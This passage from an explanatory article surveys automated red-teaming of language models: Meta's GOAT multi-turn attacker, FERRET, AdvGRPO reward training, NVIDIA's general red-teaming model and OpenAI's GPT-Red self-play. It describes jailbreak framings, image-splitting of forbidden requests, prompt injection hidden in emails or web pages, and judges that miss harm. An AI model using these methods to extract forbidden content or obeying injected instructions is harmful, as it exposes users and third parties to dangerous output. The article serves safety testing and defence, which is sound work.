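The judge can also err in the other direction. It evaluates each reply separately, and Wang and colleagues warn that their own judge, which also works this way, can miss harm that appears only when several replies are put together. If GOAT's attacker drew out a forbidden answer in pieces that were each harmless alone, the judge would have scored the attack as a failure.

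## Use, re-testing and successors, 2025 to 2026

Six months after the preprint, Meta announced that it was using GOAT to test its own models. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's 5 April announcement of the Llama 4 models, describes the agent as simulating "medium-skilled adversarial actors" over several turns. According to Meta, GOAT covered the known risks while expert red teamers worked on newer ones, and the company found weaknesses faster. Pavlova and colleagues had built the agent for that division of labour. The announcement gives no GOAT success rates for Llama 4 and no count of the faults the agent found, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

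A year later, Meta was testing a newer model, Muse Spark, with an attacker much like GOAT's. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, describes the attacker as a helpful-only version of Muse Spark that receives written guidelines and techniques from experienced red teamers and talks to the target for up to five turns. Meta says a 2025 paper by Kritz and colleagues inspired this attacker. Unlike GOAT's attacker, it repeatedly attempts the same goal, improves on failed attempts, and stops when one succeeds.

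This attacker was the last of five stages. Meta used it only on requests that hadn't produced a forbidden answer through direct prompting, stock jailbreak templates or two rounds of more elaborate single messages. Meta obtained forbidden answers to 44.6% of the requests from Muse Spark, 37.6% from GPT-5.4, 31.7% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals cover all five stages, not just the multi-turn attacker. Meta concluded that multi-turn jailbreaks were still an unsolved problem for every leading model it tested.

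In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave a rate of 0.5% for the updated model on a test with the same name, compared with 25.2% for the original Muse Spark. The original model had scored 44.6% in April. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also fell between the two reports, from 81.7% to 51.0%, so the test or its settings probably changed. Comparing the two July figures for Muse Spark is therefore safer than comparing July's with April's.

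### Public versions of GOAT

Anyone can run a version of GOAT through garak, but the default settings suit a quick check. By default, garak picks five goals at random from the 100 in JailbreakBench. If all five succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 48% to 100%, and if none do, it is 0% to about 52%. A user can switch to all 100 goals with one setting.

Even then, the score wouldn't be comparable with Meta's, because garak uses a small attacker by default and counts successes differently. Meta's judge read every reply in a conversation. In garak, one judge can end a conversation early, but a separate detector decides the result by scoring only the final turn. If the judge misses a forbidden answer on turn two, the conversation continues and the detector never checks that answer. If the judge wrongly flags an answer, the attack ends early, and the detector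 can still score it as a failure. Both errors tend to lower the score.

The garak documentation also recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model that fills more than one role may miss violations. A developer who keeps the models, goals and settings fixed can still use garak to compare two versions of a chatbot or to find conversations that went wrong.

Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, offers another version of GOAT. Its page *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs* repeats the preprint's 97% success rate against "Llama 3.1" without mentioning that Meta tested the smallest model in that family. Meta also used its own attacker, so Promptfoo users may get a different rate.

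Researchers outside Meta have mostly re-run GOAT as a baseline for their own attacks. *PLAGUE* and *SEMA*, for example, did so with other models in place of Meta's attacker. Meta's researchers later re-tested GOAT with a helpful-only attacker, as in the original paper, and got much lower success rates.

### FERRET and the search for a good opening

That re-test appears in *FERRET*, which Meta published in March 2026. Three of its four authors had also worked on GOAT. They wanted to remove GOAT's need for a list of specific goals, because the list takes effort to write and limits the test to harms someone has already thought of.

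FERRET starts from a policy, a general description of content that the target should not produce. The attacker writes an opening message, the target answers, and a judge marks the attempt as a success or failure. The program logs the result and shows the attacker a sample of past openings when it writes the next one. FERRET then develops each opening into a full conversation, much as GOAT would. The attacker may also invent techniques that aren't in its instructions, but none of the experiments measures how much this helps.

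The attacks can include images. The attacker marks the parts of its message that should become images, and a set of tools produces them. Of the three image techniques, one moves the unsafe context into an image, another puts the forbidden instruction in an image, and the third splits the request between image and text.

For the comparison, GOAT received the same techniques and policies as FERRET. A third method, FLIRT, uses feedback to improve single prompts and doesn't hold a conversation. GOAT and FERRET each had three turns, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged the results. The rates are shares of 3,900 attacks.

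| Target | FLIRT | GOAT | FERRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Pavlova and colleagues reported 94% for GPT-4o in the ICML paper, compared with 15.2% in FERRET's experiment. Much of the gap could come from how successes were counted. The ICML figure is the share of goals that succeeded at least once in ten conversations, while the FERRET figure is the share of individual conversations that succeeded. If every conversation had an independent 15.2% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 81% of the time. Real goals differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower.

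The effects of the other differences are harder to quantify. GOAT had three turns instead of five, used four of its original seven techniques alongside the three for images, and was scored by a different judge. It also worked from a broad policy, although it was designed for a specific goal. Any of these could have lowered its score, so the 15.2% doesn't show that GPT-4o had become safer or that the ICML result was wrong.

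FERRET's lead over GOAT is modest. If the 3,900 conversations were independent, the gaps on Maverick and GPT-4o would be too large to attribute to chance, while the 1.5-point gap on Claude Haiku would be borderline. But FERRET's conversations are not independent, because each opening draws on earlier ones. FERRET and FLIRT also received three examples for each policy and technique, and the paper mentions none for GOAT, so some of FERRET's lead may come from the examples.

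The choice of past attempts shown to FERRET's attacker affected its success rate on Maverick more than the choice between GOAT and FERRET did. The rate was 21.7% in the main experiment, where the attacker saw a random mix of successes and failures. It rose to 33.0% when the attacker saw only successes and fell to 16.2% when it saw only failures, below the 18.1% for GOAT, which has no memory of earlier conversations. The attacker might have reached 33.0% partly by repeating what had worked, but this experiment didn't measure variety. In the main experiment, FERRET's attacks were more varied than GOAT's on all three targets, by a score based on how much their text and images differed.

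Trained human labellers also checked 1,000 of the FERRET conversations with Maverick and found violations in 27.4%, which the paper treats as agreement with Llama Guard's 21.7%. They checked only 250 of FERRET's single-message attacks and found violations in 6%, while Llama Guard's rate was 13.7%. Llama Guard seems to have missed violations in conversations and flagged too many in single messages. The labellers didn't check any GOAT conversations, so the size of Llama Guard's error there is unknown.

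### Attackers that learn by training

FERRET's attacker improves by reading a log, without changes to its weights. Other groups in 2026 trained the attacker itself. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares training with prompting most clearly, because it tests the same models with the same instructions before and after training.

Their method, AdvGRPO, has the attacker try each goal several times against GPT-4.1. A judge gives each reply three scores from 0 to 10: *a* for how well it matches the goal, *c* for how harmful it is and *d* for how detailed it is. The main reward is

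r = a(c + d) / 200.

An off-topic reply earns nothing, however harmful it is. The program then compares each attempt's reward with the average μ and standard deviation σ of its group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ.

Training makes messages with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Every turn has its own reward, so the attacker learns which messages worked as well as whether the whole conversation succeeded. A second reward scores the attacker's own messages and drops to zero when the attacker starts answering the forbidden request itself. GOAT's attacker sometimes makes this mistake too.

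The final tests used conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1 and a separate judge. The training goals came from AdvBench, and the test goals came from a held-out set of AdvBench goals and from HarmBench, a different collection.

| Attacker | AdvBench, untrained | AdvBench, trained | HarmBench, untrained | HarmBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
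| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |

Before training, the larger attacker scored 23 points higher than the smaller one on HarmBench. Training reduced that lead to 6.5 points. The attackers were trained against the same target model used in this test, but the larger one also succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three models that were not used in its training.

The untrained attackers are only a rough stand-in for GOAT, because Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run GOAT and their models were small and had ordinary safety training. But they did test the idea that an attacker mainly needs to be willing. A Qwen2.5 14B model stripped of its refusals scored 55.0% on HarmBench, slightly below the ordinary version's 60.0%. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to be unsafe scored only 11.5%, although the same model reached 35.5% when it followed Crescendo's method.

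An attacker model that never refuses can still perform poorly, and its instructions can make a threefold difference to its results. Meta's helpful-only model might do better than these attackers because it was trained on borderline requests.

Training also made the attacks less varied. The AdvGRPO attackers came to rely on a few framings, especially requests for help with a thriller or crime novel, so a developer could see a 90% success rate but learn about only one or two weaknesses. In single-message tests, a bonus for less predictable text increased the variety slightly but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and most of the new framings were still fictional or professional scenarios.

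The same narrowness may limit the use of these attackers for defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7B chat model alongside the 14B attacker, and the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. The rate for a collection of role-play jailbreaks that users had shared online fell less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the chat model had been trained on too few kinds of attack.

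An attacker trained on some kinds of goal may also improve less on others. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B at the chip company NVIDIA to pursue any attack goal described in ordinary language. A much larger model turned each goal into specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request, and wrote a checklist for judging the reply. On the kinds of goal used in training, the success rate was 85%, compared with 33.9% before this training. On new kinds, it was 29.4%, compared with 20.9%.

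A language model judged the familiar goals and garak's rule-based detectors judged the new ones, so the fall from 85% to 29.4% doesn't measure lost skill. The gains from training on each set are more informative, at 51 points on familiar goals and about 8.5 on new ones. Some of the new goals had no successes before or after training because the larger model had changed the goal while rewriting it, which lowered both averages. Padmakumar and colleagues found that success on some new goals peaked early in training, a sign that the attacker was overfitting to the familiar ones.

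OpenAI trained an attacker on a far larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of one of its main models. The attacker and a group of defenders trained at the same time, a method called self-play. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and a defender earns one for resisting and still finishing its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

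GPT-Red's training included attempts to get forbidden answers in conversation, but most of the published results concern prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The results therefore can't be compared with GOAT's, but they do show how GPT-Red compares with a model that was only prompted to attack. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 with the same tools made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

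Prompting alone could still produce effective attackers. On another set of prompt-injection tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red teamers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could try attacks on the target first. In a separate experiment, a prompted helpful-only attacker succeeded more often when it could see each result and revise its attack than when it used the same number of queries on independent tries. That supports GOAT's idea of adapting to the target's last reply, although these attackers revised a message between trials, while GOAT has to continue the same conversation.

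Wallace and colleagues also found the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths led it to target each one's weakness. Defenders trained against a self-play attacker also became more robust than those trained against a prompted one, and improved faster. For a company that wants to use attacks as training data, this is probably the best reason to train the attacker.

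### Reasons to keep a prompted attacker

Cost is the obvious reason, though the cost varies with the alternative. Few organisations could repeat OpenAI's training run, but Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers for 200 steps on one machine with four graphics processors, with the added cost of using GPT-4.1 as target and judge. A company that tests models regularly could afford that.

A prompted attacker is also easier to keep up to date. A tester can swap in a better model the day it comes out, while a trained attacker needs another training run to benefit from a new base model. The results with the untrained Qwen models show how much a stronger attacker can add.

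Adding a technique is just as simple, and a tester can have GOAT use only the new one, so even methods that seldom succeed can be tested properly. Training by reward, by contrast, favours whatever works most often. This difference may shrink, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red also follows examples and general guidance about which strategy to use.

The notes that GOAT's attacker writes at each turn let a developer sort hundreds of failed conversations by technique and see where the target is weak. AdvGRPO's most successful attackers write only the message. AdvGRPO's reasoning version also writes out its thoughts, but its training rewards it for sounding concise and committed to the attack, which could make those thoughts a worse guide to why it chose a message. GOAT's notes may also be inaccurate, so a developer would need to replay an attack without the named technique to find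 out whether the technique made it work.
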